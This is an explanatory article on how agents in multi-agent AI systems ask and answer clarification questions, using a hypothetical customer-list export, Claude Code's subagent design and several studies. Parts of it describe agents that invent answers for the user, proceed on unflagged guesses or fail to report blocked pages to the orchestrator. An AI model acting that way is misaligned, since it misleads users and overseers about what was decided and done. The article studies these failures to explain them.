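# Clarification requests between agents in multi-agent AI systems

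## How a question travels between agents

A clarification request is a question that an agent asks because its instruction is ambiguous or lacks something the agent needs. When one AI model works for one user, the question goes to the user, who wrote the instruction and usually knows what it meant. In many newer systems, one model divides a task and hands the parts to other models. A model that cannot make sense of its part may then have to ask another model, which may have no more information than it does. In some systems it cannot ask anyone. Clarification helps only if the model asks for it, the question reaches an agent or person who can answer it, and the answer comes back in time to be useful.

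### Agents, contexts and briefs

A language model takes in text and produces text. Software around the model turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, and observes the outcome. A tool may be a web search, a database query or a command that edits a file. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

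An agent's context is the text in front of the model at a given step: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened, and the output of its tools. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026) uses the phrase "what the model sees". A model can draw on its training to say what companies usually mean by an inactive customer, but a particular company's definition has to be in the context or available through a tool. Otherwise the model can only guess, and its general knowledge will make the guess sound reasonable.

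The orchestrator is the agent that receives the task, divides it and gives the parts to other agents. A subagent works on one of these parts, usually in its own context. A brief is the written instruction one agent gives another when handing over a task, and a handoff is any transfer of a brief, result or other message between agents. The orchestrator and subagent may well be the same model, but they still count as two agents because, as Reid and colleagues point out, each running instance has its own context. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for, in the simplest case the user who typed the request.

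The separation of contexts is deliberate. A subagent may read forty files to settle one point, and the orchestrator needs only the answer. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026), an engineer's account of his own sessions with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, argues that the purpose of subagents is this separation more than speed. The drawback is that subagents are disposable by design, so only the orchestrator builds up an understanding of the job over the session, including the reasons behind earlier decisions.

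According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a new subagent usually does not see the user's conversation or the files that the orchestrator has already read. It works from a message in which the orchestrator summarises the task. It also has its own tools, and most subagents load the project's standing instruction files. One exception, the fork, inherits the whole conversation. It is still easy to overestimate what a subagent receives. Garg had switched on "skills" (packaged instructions for a kind of work) in his main session and assumed that the subagents would follow them too, but they did so only if the orchestrator passed the skills on.

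Much therefore depends on the brief. Anthropic's engineers concluded that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for its task. They had first let the lead agent of their Research feature write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. *AOrchestra* (2026), a system that automates the creation of subagents, has a fuller template, with slots for the task, the context, the user's original question and the available tools. The version for one benchmark also gives the subagent five guidelines on how to work and when to finish, but none covers what to do when it cannot interpret the task.

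An agent can avoid writing a thin brief by passing on everything it has. Reid and colleagues found this in some customer-facing systems in mid-2026, where a router agent sends a query to a specialist agent along with the full original context, leaving little room for misunderstanding between the two. An orchestrator that did the same for every subagent would lose much of the isolation that Garg values. The full conversation also helps only if it contains the answer to the receiving agent's question.

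### The customer list

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an orchestrator to move the company's customer list to a new system "without the inactive ones". The orchestrator starts two subagents, one to export the list from the old system and one to import it into the new one. It tells the exporting agent to "export active customers". The exporting agent finds no column in the database that marks customers as active, but it finds two that could indicate this, last login and last purchase.

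The handoff has already made the ambiguity harder to notice. A reader of "without the inactive ones" might think to ask which customers the person had in mind, whereas "active customers" sounds like a category that the database ought to contain. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) measured a more serious version of this shift, in which the text was a restriction that should have stopped the next agent. The experimenters changed how the restriction entered that agent's context, for instance by summarising it or putting a deadline in front of it. With three of these changes, a second model that audited the handoffs found part of the restriction missing in 28 to 31 percent of cases. It found no loss where the restriction went directly to the model that had to act on it. The percentages do not apply to the export, because the changes were deliberate and a prohibition differs from a description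 of customers, but meaning could plausibly be lost there in the same way.

The exporting agent lacks three things.

The exporting agent does not know the name of the table that the importing agent expects. The name is already in the system, in the importing agent's brief or configuration. If the exporting agent can open that configuration with its tools, it does not need to ask anyone.

The exporting agent does not know which date format to use. This is a shared choice, since any reasonable format will do if both agents use it. The exporting agent could pick one and announce it. If it doesn't announce its choice, the new system may record 7 October as 10 July.

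The agent also does not know what the user means by "inactive". A customer who browses every week but last bought something three years ago is active by login date and inactive by purchase date, while someone who orders by telephone and never logs in is the reverse. Even with the right column, the agent would need a cut-off date. Only the user knows which column and date they mean, because no agent or file contains that information.

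| What is missing | Can the orchestrator answer? | Can the importing agent answer? | Can the user answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table name | Yes, if it wrote the name into the other brief or can look it up | Yes | Probably not |
| Date format | Yes, and it can tell both agents | Yes, by agreement with the exporting agent | Yes, but has no reason to care |
| Meaning of "inactive" | No, it has only the user's phrase | No | Yes |

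The kind of fact depends on what the system contains and little on the subject matter. If the company had written in the project's standing instructions that a customer becomes inactive two years after the last purchase, the meaning of "inactive" would be a fact held in the system, and the exporting agent might have read it at the start. If the user had instead mentioned the rule earlier in the conversation, the orchestrator would have it but the exporting agent would not.

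The questions raised by the semiconductor brief can be sorted the same way. Dividing the search among the subagents was a shared choice that the orchestrator could have made in one line. The user may have said in the query which shortage they cared about, or may have left it unstated.

### Routes for a question

A channel is any way for an agent to send a question and receive the answer before it finishes its task. The exporting agent could send its question to the orchestrator, to a peer, or through the orchestrator to the human. It could also have no channel.

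The orchestrator is the obvious agent to ask first, since it wrote the brief. The orchestrator prompt in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) allows a running subagent to request an adjustment. The orchestrator inspects the subagent's state and supporting evidence, and can then change the task, context, tools or budget while the same attempt continues. Asking the orchestrator would settle the date format at once and probably the table name. It may not settle the meaning of "inactive", because the orchestrator has read only one more phrase than the exporting agent has.

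A peer is another agent at the same level. Here it is the importing agent, which is the best one to ask about the table name. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studied systems in which each agent had private files, a directory of the other agents and a tool for sending them messages. Some systems don't let peers message each other. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* says subagents report to the main conversation and don't talk to one another, although the product's documentation now allows some messages between named agents. The risk is asking a peer about something it has never seen. The importing agent sees only part of the job and may not say that it doesn't know.

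Only the route to the human reaches someone who knows what "inactive" means. Taking this route is called escalation, which means passing a question to someone with more knowledge or authority, and ultimately to the principal. It is the longest route because the question goes up through two handoffs and the answer comes down through two more, and an agent may summarise the message at each one. The question reaches the human only if the orchestrator notices that it does not know the answer.

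*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a shorter path. Midway through a task, a support agent finds that a customer has two active orders but has mentioned cancelling only one. The agent sends a human a question with a fixed set of options and a default that applies if nobody replies within a set time. In the customer list example, the options might be last login and last purchase. The default lets work continue when the user is away, but it is a guess made in advance.

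Some systems have no route for a question. In June 2025, Anthropic's Research feature ran its subagents synchronously, so the lead agent waited for a whole set of them to finish before it continued. In the meantime, the lead could not steer the subagents, and they could not coordinate with each other. *AgentHabit* (2026), a classification of how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes five responses to missing information: asking and waiting, asking while going ahead, going ahead on a flagged assumption, going ahead on an unflagged assumption, and silently leaving out whatever depended on the missing fact. Only the last three are possible when an agent has no channel for questions.

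Of the remaining options, flagging the assumption is clearly the best. The exporting agent filters by last purchase within a year and says so in its result, and the orchestrator can check with the user and order a second export if needed. The agent could also return its question instead of a list. Neither option gives the subagent a channel for getting an answer while it works, because it has finished by the time anyone replies, and a correction requires another run. But the result still shows the orchestrator that "active" had to be interpreted, which it would not if the agent filtered by last login and reported only that it had exported the active customers.

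### Where the question can fail

A wrong customer list looks much the same whatever caused the error, so someone has to read the agents' messages to find out at which of five points the question failed.

1. There is no channel. The exporting agent may register the ambiguity perfectly well and still have nowhere to send a question. Claude Code withholds from its ordinary subagents the tool that puts questions to the user.

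2. There is a channel and the agent does not use it. The exporting agent could write to the orchestrator, and filters by last login instead. The MAST taxonomy, a list of fourteen ways in which multi-agent systems fail, gives the unasked question an entry of its own. Shekkizhar and colleagues have "silent leads", agents in charge of a task that never contact the listed peers who hold the missing documents.

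3. The question reaches an answerer without the fact. The orchestrator cannot say what the user meant by "inactive". If it admits this, little harm follows, because it can escalate or the exporting agent can try elsewhere. One analyst in the runs of Shekkizhar and colleagues opened its reply with a warning that it had a single email and none of the reports at issue.

4. The answerer invents an answer. An invented answer comes from a model that does not hold the fact and does not say so. The orchestrator replies that active customers are those with a purchase in the past twelve months, and the exporting agent has no way to tell this from a rule that the user laid down. It may well have been better off with its own guess, which it could at least have flagged as one. In the same study some peers worked from assumptions in their briefs and never mentioned the gap.

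5. A good answer comes too late, or nobody acts on it. The user replies "two years since the last purchase" when the import has already run, or the reply reaches the orchestrator and goes no further. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded both: a specialist whose assessment was ready only after the lead had filed the final memo, and a coordinator that obtained the legal record it had asked for and never passed it to the agent that needed it.

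## Claude Code: subagents that cannot question the user

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. The agent in the main conversation is the orchestrator and can start subagents for parts of a job. It can also ask the user for clarification with the AskUserQuestion tool, which ordinary subagents do not have. If the exporting agent in the customer list example were a Claude Code subagent, it would have no direct way to ask the user which of the two plausible columns they meant.

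Soldani (2026) warns that Claude Code's interfaces and limits change weekly. His *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, which he checked against Anthropic's documentation, covers version 2.1.322 as of 12 November 2026.

### From brief to report

According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* (as of 23 November 2026), the main agent chooses a subagent by comparing the task with the descriptions of those available. It then starts the subagent by calling a tool named Agent, with a brief that the main agent writes. The built-in types include Explore, which searches files but cannot edit them; Plan, which does the research for a plan; and a general-purpose agent that can read and edit files. A user can ask for a particular subagent by name, but the main agent still writes the brief, so the subagent works from a paraphrase of the user's message.

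Besides the brief, Claude Code gives the new subagent the instructions for its type, the project's standing instructions (the CLAUDE.md files), a snapshot of the code repository's state, and any skills listed in its definition. It does not pass on the main agent's saved notes from earlier sessions. The Explore and Plan subagents also don't get the CLAUDE.md files, which keeps them fast and cheap to run.

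These exclusions could determine whether the exporting agent has the company's definition of "inactive". If the definition is in CLAUDE.md, a general-purpose subagent will have it, but an Explore subagent sent ahead to look at the database will not. If the main agent wrote the definition in its own notes last month, a new subagent will have it only if the brief repeats it.

By default, the subagent runs in the background while the user and the main agent carry on. When the subagent finishes, its final report reaches the main agent in a later turn. Claude Code marks the report as an automated event so that the main agent does not mistake it for a message from the user. The subagent's searches, opened files and failed attempts stay in its own transcript.

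Subagents can start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. An exporting agent on the third layer would depend on two other agents to pass any uncertainty up to the main conversation.

### The question tool

Claude could always ask questions in plain text, but Anthropic's developers found that users took too long to answer them. *Seeing like an agent* (Anthropic, 2026), written by an engineer on the product, describes three attempts to improve on this. The team first attached questions to the tool with which Claude submits a plan. This confused the model, because the answers might contradict the plan submitted with them. The team then told Claude to write its questions in a fixed text format, but it added sentences, dropped options or abandoned the format. The third attempt was AskUserQuestion, a separate tool that Claude can call at any point. It opens a dialog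 and blocks the agent's loop until the user answers.

Each call can carry up to four questions, with two to four options each. For the customer list, the options for one question could be last login or last purchase, and those for another could be cut-off dates. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, the agent can wait indefinitely for the answer, and an application can also let the user type their own reply. Claude uses the tool most in plan mode, where it explores the code and asks questions before proposing changes.

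Claude Code removes the AskUserQuestion tool from every subagent except a fork, even if a developer lists the tool in the subagent's definition. The developer guide describes the tool as "not currently available in subagents spawned via the Agent tool".

A background subagent has no tool for asking the user a question, so it does not stop to wait for an answer. The user sees no dialog, and the main agent learns that something was unclear only if the subagent mentions it in its report or in a message.

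Neither document gives a reason for the removal. A plausible one is to limit interruptions, since up to 20 subagents can run at once by default, but Claude Code already lets background subagents interrupt the user for permission. When a subagent tries to run a command that requires approval, Claude Code shows a prompt in the main session that names the subagent and lets the user approve or deny that one call.

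A permission prompt may let the user catch a wrong guess. The user could read the export command, see that it filters by last login, and deny it. This works only if the user is attentive and no rule already allows the command. The prompt also appears only after the subagent has guessed, because it is only for approving or denying a particular action.

### Messages, forks and teams

A background subagent still has SendMessage, a tool for writing to other agents. It receives a list of addresses, including one for the main agent, only if at least one other agent in the session has a name. Claude can name subagents when the user has enabled agent teams, a feature that is off by default, so an ordinary subagent will usually have no list and may not know that it can write to the main agent. AskUserQuestion stops the agent until the answer arrives, but Anthropic describes no such pause for SendMessage.

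Messages in the other direction work better. A subagent treats a message from the agent that launched it as part of its instructions and can change course mid-task. The user can also open a running subagent's transcript and type to it. Anyone who knows that the exporting agent needs a definition of "inactive" can therefore supply it fairly easily. The exporting agent could also message the main agent, which could ask the user through AskUserQuestion and send the answer back. Claude Code supports each of these steps, but both agents would have to think of using them. A developer can also build a dedicated tool for asking the orchestrator, since subagents keep all tools from outside servers.

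A fork has less need to ask questions because it starts with the parent's whole conversation, system prompt and tools. It returns only its final result. By default, the main agent can start forks on its own, in terminal sessions since version 2.1.232 and elsewhere since version 2.1.302. For work that needs the same background, a fork costs less than a fresh subagent because it can reuse text the model has already processed for the parent.

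A fork will have the two-year rule if the user mentioned it an hour ago. If the user wrote only "without the inactive ones", the fork has that phrase instead of the misleading "active customers", but the phrase doesn't specify which column the user meant. However, Soldani warns that a casually created subagent may inherit the conversation it was supposed to audit independently.

It is unclear whether a fork can use AskUserQuestion. A fork receives exactly the same tools as its parent, so a fork of the main conversation should have it. But the developer guide says the tool is unavailable to subagents started through the Agent tool, which can also start forks. Even if a fork has AskUserQuestion, calling it may fail. A fork at the depth limit, for example, still has the Agent tool but gets an error when it calls it.

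Agent teams allow the most open communication. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes them, as of 24 October 2026, as experimental and available only in interactive sessions. Each teammate is a separate Claude Code session with its own context and a mailbox. Teammates can write to each other and to the lead, and the user can write to any of them. The exporting agent could ask the importing agent for the table name and agree on a date format with it.

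A teammate unsure what "inactive" means would still have to ask the lead or wait until the user checked in. AskUserQuestion is not on Anthropic's list of extra tools that teammates keep and background subagents lose. Teams also use significantly more tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) than a single session.

Plan approval in agent teams does little to catch misunderstandings. If the lead is in plan mode when it starts a teammate, the teammate must send the lead a plan for approval. Anthropic explains that Claude Code approves this plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. A plan to filter customers by last login would be approved, and the user could object only if a later command needed permission.

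### Working without a channel

An orchestrator can partly make up for a subagent's inability to ask questions by writing a fuller brief. Anthropic advises users to set a clear scope for a subagent and to specify what it should return. Soldani proposes four elements for any instruction to an agent: the outcome, the context, the boundaries and the evidence that would show success. A fuller brief uses few extra tokens, but it helps only with gaps that the orchestrator can foresee. An orchestrator that assumes "active customers" is a database column will not define the term. A longer brief may also contain more errors.

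The main agent can get some of the information it lacks by sending a subagent to look first. An Explore subagent could report that the database has one column for last login and another for last purchase. The main agent could then ask the user which one to use and include the answer in the brief for the export. Plan mode already works roughly this way. This adds another run, a delay and an interruption for the user, which is worthwhile for a customer list but probably not for a small edit.

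A subagent that flags an assumption in its report creates almost no extra work if the assumption is right. If it is wrong, the company may have to undo an import as well as run the export again. The main agent also has to notice the assumption and pass it on, and can easily leave it out when summarizing for the user.

The subagent can instead stop and return its question. That avoids the wrong export, but the run produces no list and there is a wait until the user replies. Stopping would be a poor way to settle a shared choice such as the date format. It makes more sense before a deletion, which a second run can't correct.

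After either kind of report, the orchestrator needs another run to use the answer. It can start a new subagent or resume the old one with a message. A new subagent starts with only the new brief and has to read the database's documentation again. A resumed one keeps its full history, including its reasons for asking, and can reuse text that the model has already processed. Resuming is usually better, but Explore and Plan subagents run once and cannot be resumed. Before version 2.1.304, a subagent could lose its most recent work if the main agent resumed it right after it finished, as could happen when the answer came quickly.

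### Why Anthropic keeps the contexts apart

Most of these substitutes are needed because subagents don't share everything with the main agent. Anthropic argues against full sharing because every file and tangent in a long session stays in the main agent's context, slowing responses and raising costs. As a rule of thumb, it recommends subagents for work that involves ten or more files, or three or more independent pieces.

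It also recommends subagents for reviews, because a fresh one does not share the assumptions of the agent that wrote the code. The missing context is useful here, since a reviewer that kept asking the main agent why it wrote the code a certain way would soon pick up the same assumptions.

Garg's account from July 2026 describes a failure of this separation. He had four subagents working on a .NET codebase when the main agent suggested checking on them. He agreed, expecting a short status summary. Instead, the tool copied a running subagent's raw transcript into the main agent's context, adding tens of thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning and tool output. A second status check did the same, and the transcripts stayed in context for every later turn. When Garg had the main agent assess the effect, it estimated that these checks had used more tokens than all the subagents' duplicated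 reading. Garg presents this comparison as the agent's own account because he had no token counts for individual calls.

Garg's experience is a good argument against moving transcripts between agents, but a weaker one against letting agents ask questions. "Does active mean a recent login or a recent purchase?" adds only ten words to the orchestrator's context, and the answer adds fewer. The wait, the interruption, and the evidence the orchestrator sometimes needs before it can answer are larger drawbacks, but none comes close to the burden of tens of thousands of tokens.

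Garg also found that two of his subagents, with different tasks in the same part of the code, each had to work out the same architecture and testing conventions from scratch. He concluded that tasks which need the same understanding should usually stay with one agent. This would also remove some questions, since a single subagent that both exported and imported the customer list would not need to ask anyone for a table name or a date format.

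Anthropic similarly advises against subagents for work that requires agents to coordinate, and its documentation recommends the main conversation for tasks with frequent back-and-forth. This is sensible when the orchestrator can tell in advance which tasks will raise questions, but the export task looks self-contained until the subagent opens the database.

Anthropic's engineers had already run into the limits of separate contexts in 2025, when the lead agent in the Research feature wrote short briefs about semiconductors. They responded by having the lead agent write more detailed briefs.

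Claude Code's later development shows which remedies Anthropic has since built, though not what became of the Research feature, which is a different product. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had replaced Claude's to-do list with shared tasks, partly because subagents could not coordinate on the old list. Judging by Soldani's version dates, Claude Code had forks on by default in terminal sessions by late August 2026, and the wider default and the fix for memory loss in resumed subagents followed by mid-November. By November, the main agent could also redirect a running subagent, which the lead agent in the Research feature could not do in 2025.

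Most of these changes give the subagent more context at the start or let others correct it later. Apart from SendMessage, they do little to help a subagent report a gap it notices.

### An experiment on separate contexts

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) measured how delegation affects accuracy, using its own setup rather than Claude Code. Each request asked for several unrelated facts: the release years of five books, the ages at which Nobel laureates won their prizes, the growth rates of four economies, or the launch years of four products. One set of requests covered facts from before the models' training cutoffs, and another covered later facts, which the models could not have learned in training.

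The paper tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B in four setups. In the first, the model had no tools. In the second, a single agent searched the web. The other two used an orchestrator without web access, which had to delegate each item to a subagent in one setup and could choose to answer from memory in the other. The subagent (the paper's term is "executor") ran on the same model as the orchestrator. It started afresh for every brief, could make two searches and open three pages, and returned only its final answer. It had no tool for asking the orchestrator questions.

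| Setup | Average accuracy, facts before the cutoff | Average accuracy, facts after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

On average, delegation made little difference on older facts and lowered scores by about ten percentage points on recent ones, but the effect varied widely between models. On recent growth rates, GPT-5 scored 89 percent as a single agent and 35 percent under forced delegation. Qwen did better with forced delegation than without it in six of its eight conditions.

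These results do not refute Garg. No request had more than five items, so a single agent's context stayed fairly short and separate contexts had little benefit. The four models also date from 2025, and newer ones may delegate better. But the tasks were about as easy to divide as tasks can be, and information still got lost between the agents.

### Which losses a question could have repaired

Some of the errors were already in the orchestrator's brief. The sample request that Stojanovska and colleagues print is for the release year of "each of the following" and lists titles without saying that they are books. The orchestrators often added what kind of work each title was. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 did so in up to 98 percent of its briefs on older books, and 93 percent of these additions were correct. For books from 2026, which it could not have known, only 6 percent of its additions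 were correct. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain, because a judge model identified the additions and the reported human check covers a different judgement, but the drop from 93 to 6 percent is too large for this to matter much.

One of the 2026 books was *The Night We Met*, a novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name, and the subagent correctly answered 2015. Letting the subagent ask questions would not have helped, because the brief was clear and the subagent had no reason to doubt it. The orchestrator should have asked the user, because the title fitted both a novel and a song and only the user knew which they wanted.

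*The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, is a better example of where a question from the subagent could have helped. The orchestrator, GPT-5, asked for the release year of "the most notable film or short film" with that title. The subagent's search results mentioned the novel three times but gave no good answer for a film. It guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted that. The subagent could have asked whether the work had to be a film. The orchestrator did not know that it was a novel, but could have replied that the user had given only a title, and the subagent could then have reported the book. The subagent might have achieved the same result by mentioning the novel in its return message.

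Forbidding such additions would also rule out helpful ones. One orchestrator added that Kristen Ashley wrote *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right book. If the brief separated the user's words from the orchestrator's guesses, the orchestrator could still add such details, and the subagent would know which parts it may question.

The subagents also did not report failures to the orchestrator. Websites often blocked the agents from opening pages. When this happened, a single agent still answered about 73 percent of the affected items correctly, compared with 54 percent under forced delegation and 52 percent under optional delegation. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another source, while an orchestrator sees only the subagent's answer. In one case, the orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked the visit. The subagent did not report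 this, and the orchestrator sent further requests that were blocked in the same way.

A question to the orchestrator could have repaired part of this loss. The orchestrator had no web access and could not have supplied the growth rate, but it had chosen the source and could have allowed another one. The researchers tested a simpler change, instructing the subagents to report any page they could not open. On recent growth rates, GPT-5 rose from 43 to 51 percent under optional delegation and from 35 to 44 percent under forced delegation. The gpt-oss model fell by eight and nine points. With only 30 requests per condition, three of these four changes lie within the original margin of error, so the instruction may have had no real effect. The subagents also reported the problem only after they had finished, so the test shows little about what an exchange during the run could achieve.

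Orchestrators sometimes rejected correct answers from subagents. A gpt-oss subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but its orchestrator put the date at 2022 from memory and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators openly challenged only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of correct answers. Far more often, they sent the same task out again, doing so after 6.4 percent of correct answers on older facts and 8.8 percent on recent ones. Repeating a task does not necessarily lower accuracy, but it uses extra calls.

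Here the orchestrator, rather than the subagent, needed to ask a question. Asking "Where did you find 2016?" would have taken less work than a second search and given the orchestrator some reason to trust the answer. The experimental setup did not allow this, because every call started a new subagent with no knowledge of the first. In Claude Code, the main agent could resume the same subagent and ask, unless that subagent was an Explore or Plan agent.

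The final group of errors involved no subagent. When delegation was optional, the orchestrators answered 21 percent of the items from memory. The gpt-oss model gave 2021 as the release year of *The Room on Rue Amélie* and credited the book to the wrong author, but it found the correct year, 2018, when it had to delegate the item. A better channel between the agents would not have prevented this mistake, because the model answered without delegating.

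## Three built channels: ChatDev, a parent-question tool and Agent2Agent

The subagents in the experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues had no way to ask questions, and ordinary Claude Code subagents have only indirect ways. Other developers have deliberately built a channel for them. In ChatDev, a 2023 system, one agent questions another as a regular part of their conversation. A Python library by the company Vstorm gives subagents a tool for asking their orchestrator questions. Agent2Agent, a protocol for agents that may belong to different organisations, lets an agent pause a task until it receives more input.

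With any of these channels, the exporting agent from the customer list example could ask what "inactive" means. The usefulness of the reply depends on who receives the question. In ChatDev the recipient is always another model, and in Vstorm's own examples it is another model with no information beyond the user's one-line request.

### ChatDev: questions to the instructor

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) organised agents like a small software company. The user supplies a short description such as "develop a Gomoku game" (a five-in-a-row board game). Agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester then design, write and test the program without the user. All the agents ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations behind current models, so ChatDev is more useful today as an example of a design than as a measure of what agents can do.

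In ChatDev, two agents work on each subtask. The instructor says what needs doing and the assistant does it. In code review, for example, the reviewer instructs and the programmer assists. The two talk until they agree on a solution or reach the limit of ten rounds. Only the solution goes on to the next phase, so later agents do not see the discussion.

Qian and colleagues noticed that vague instructions often led to code that was incomplete, did not run or did not match the requirements. They call these faults coding hallucinations. Their remedy is "communicative dehallucination", in which the assistant asks the instructor for details before it delivers a solution. The paper writes an ordinary exchange between an instructor I and an assistant A like this:

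⟨I → A, A ⇝ I⟩

The straight arrow is an instruction and the wavy one a response. With dehallucination, the exchange becomes:

⟨I → A, ⟨A → I, I ⇝ A⟩, A ⇝ I⟩

In the new inner pair, the assistant briefly takes over the instructor's role, asks its question and gets an answer. It can do this several times before it responds to the original instruction. The outer exchange also repeats, because each round deals with one concrete problem.

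The paper's one example of such a question is a request for the exact name of an external dependency (a library the program needs) and the related class. In a hypothetical exchange about a Gomoku game, the reviewer points out that the program never draws the board. Before changing the code, the programmer asks which library and class to use for drawing. The reviewer names Tkinter and its Canvas class, and the programmer adds the import and writes the missing method.

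The drawing library is a shared choice, so the reviewer can pick one without knowing anything about the user.

To find out how much the questions helped, Qian and colleagues ran ChatDev without them and scored the resulting programs on completeness, executability and consistency. Completeness is the share of programs with no placeholder code, and executability is the share that compile and run. Consistency is the similarity between the user's description and the code, measured by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. They multiplied the three scores to get an overall quality score.

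| Version of ChatDev | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.560 | 0.880 | 0.802 | 0.395 |
| Without the assistant's questions | 0.470 | 0.840 | 0.798 | 0.309 |
| Without the agents' roles | 0.540 | 0.580 | 0.739 | 0.221 |

Quality fell by about 22 percent without the questions. (The three printed scores in that row multiply to 0.315, but this makes little difference.) Most of the fall came from completeness, while consistency with the user's description hardly changed. This would be expected if the instructor could help fill gaps in the code but could not find out what the user wanted. The evidence for that is weak, though, because the consistency score is insensitive. It fell only to 0.739 even when the agents lost their roles and quality dropped by 44 percent. A program that misunderstood the user could probably score almost as well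 as one that didn't.

It is also unclear whether the answers themselves produced the gain. Removing the questions also removes rounds of conversation, so some of the improvement may come from the extra work on the code. Testing a version with the extra rounds but no questions would have separated the two effects. Qian and colleagues don't report how often the assistants asked questions, how often the instructors answered correctly, or how many tokens the questions added. ChatDev as a whole used about 23,000 tokens per program, compared with 7,000 for GPT-Engineer, a single-agent system.

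### What the instructor knows

The instructor and the assistant receive largely symmetrical prompts. Both depend on the same short description from the user and on the solutions from earlier phases. During testing they also get new information from the error messages produced by running the program. The most common error, at 46 percent, was a missing module. The instructor has a good chance of answering a question about this error because the relevant fact is already in the system.

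Questions about the user's wishes are different, because the instructor has to make up an answer if the user's description doesn't supply one. The most frequent topic in code review, at 35 percent, was a method that the programmer had not implemented, which Qian and colleagues attribute partly to unclear requirements about what the method should do. For example, a reviewer that had to define "inactive" for a customer export would choose a column and a cut-off date, and the programmer would receive this invented answer as an instruction from the agent in charge.

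ChatDev also lets the assistant ask questions only late in the process. It can ask them during code completion, review and testing, but not during the design phase, when the agents discuss the target users, the data and the interface, or when the programmer first writes the code. By the time the assistant can ask for details, the agents have already made many of the decisions that depend on what the user wants. Asking earlier would not be enough, because the questions would still go to an agent that had never spoken to the user.

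ChatDev's agents often added features that the user hadn't requested, such as a graphical interface or rising difficulty in a game. Qian and colleagues count this as an advantage, which it probably is for a small game. But they also report that a vague request for a Snake game produces only a basic version, and that the agents may fill an information system with fixed placeholder values instead of having it read from a database. They recommend that users write clear and detailed requirements, which amounts to answering clarification questions in advance.

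In ChatDev, a question almost always gets a reply, because the software calls the instructor on each of its turns and a language model will return some text when it receives a question. The assistant therefore never waits for long, but this turn-taking doesn't prevent the instructor from inventing an answer.

### The ask_parent tool

Vstorm's library, subagents-pydantic-ai, is an add-on for Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents. Its ask_parent tool lets a subagent send questions directly to the orchestrator, which the library calls the parent. Claude Code reliably offers such direct communication only in agent teams.

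Vstorm's *Parent-Child Questions*, as of March 2026, describes two settings. The can_ask_questions setting turns the tool on for a subagent, and max_questions prevents endless loops by limiting how many questions the subagent may ask in one task. Vstorm suggests one or two questions for simple tasks, three to five for complex analysis and up to ten for exploratory work. A subagent that has used up its questions should rely on its best judgement or return a partial result.

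A low limit on questions makes their order important. If the exporting agent may ask twice and uses both questions on the table name and the date format, it will have to guess what "inactive" means. A person would probably ask about "inactive" first, since a wrong guess there would be the hardest to spot later, but a model may ask about problems in the order it encounters them.

In Vstorm's main example, a subagent has to analyse revenue but hasn't been told which period to cover. It calls ask_parent to ask whether to use the first quarter, the second quarter or the full year. The library changes the task's status to WAITING_FOR_ANSWER. The orchestrator reads the question and calls answer_subagent with the task's ID and the reply. The subagent then continues the task using the answer.

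This is a clear improvement on a subagent that can only ask a question by ending its run, because the answer doesn't require a second run. But the subagent can do nothing else while it waits. If an exporting agent could keep working, it might prepare the rest of the export while the orchestrator considered its question.

Whether the orchestrator also pauses depends on how it started the task. In synchronous mode, it is already waiting for the subagent, so it sees the question immediately and must answer before the task can continue. In asynchronous mode, it does other work and finds the question only when it calls a third tool, check_task. An orchestrator that rarely checks may leave the subagent idle for longer than the whole export would have taken. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how likely the orchestrator is to have the answer and how much damage a wrong guess would do.

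Vstorm recommends instructing the subagent to proceed with the most sensible assumption if no answer comes after a long wait, to record the assumption in its output and to mention that the results may need revision. This is a good policy, but the subagent may not be able to follow it. Vstorm's *Subagents for Pydantic AI* describes a subagent with an open question as "blocked". If the model isn't running while it waits, it can't act on the instruction, so something outside the model would have to end the wait. Vstorm's guide to the tool includes no timeout setting for this. A developer who relies on the instruction should at least test what happens when the orchestrator never replies.

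### A parent that answers for the user

The orchestrator answers the questions, but the library does nothing to ensure that the orchestrator knows the answers. In the first case in Vstorm's *Questions Example*, the user writes only "Analyze our sales data". According to the code comments, the analyst may then ask which quarter to analyse, receive the answer "Q4 2024" from the orchestrator, and complete its work. The user never mentioned a quarter, and the orchestrator has no files or earlier conversation from which it could have learned one.

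The second case has the same problem in a milder form. The user asks for a mobile app plan and later tells the orchestrator to check on its progress. The planning agent asks whether the app is for iOS, Android or both. In the sample output, the orchestrator reports this question to the user and adds that it will answer "Both platforms". The user is present and could easily have decided, but they can at least see the orchestrator's choice and object to it. The user in the sales example may receive a complete analysis without learning that anyone had to choose a quarter.

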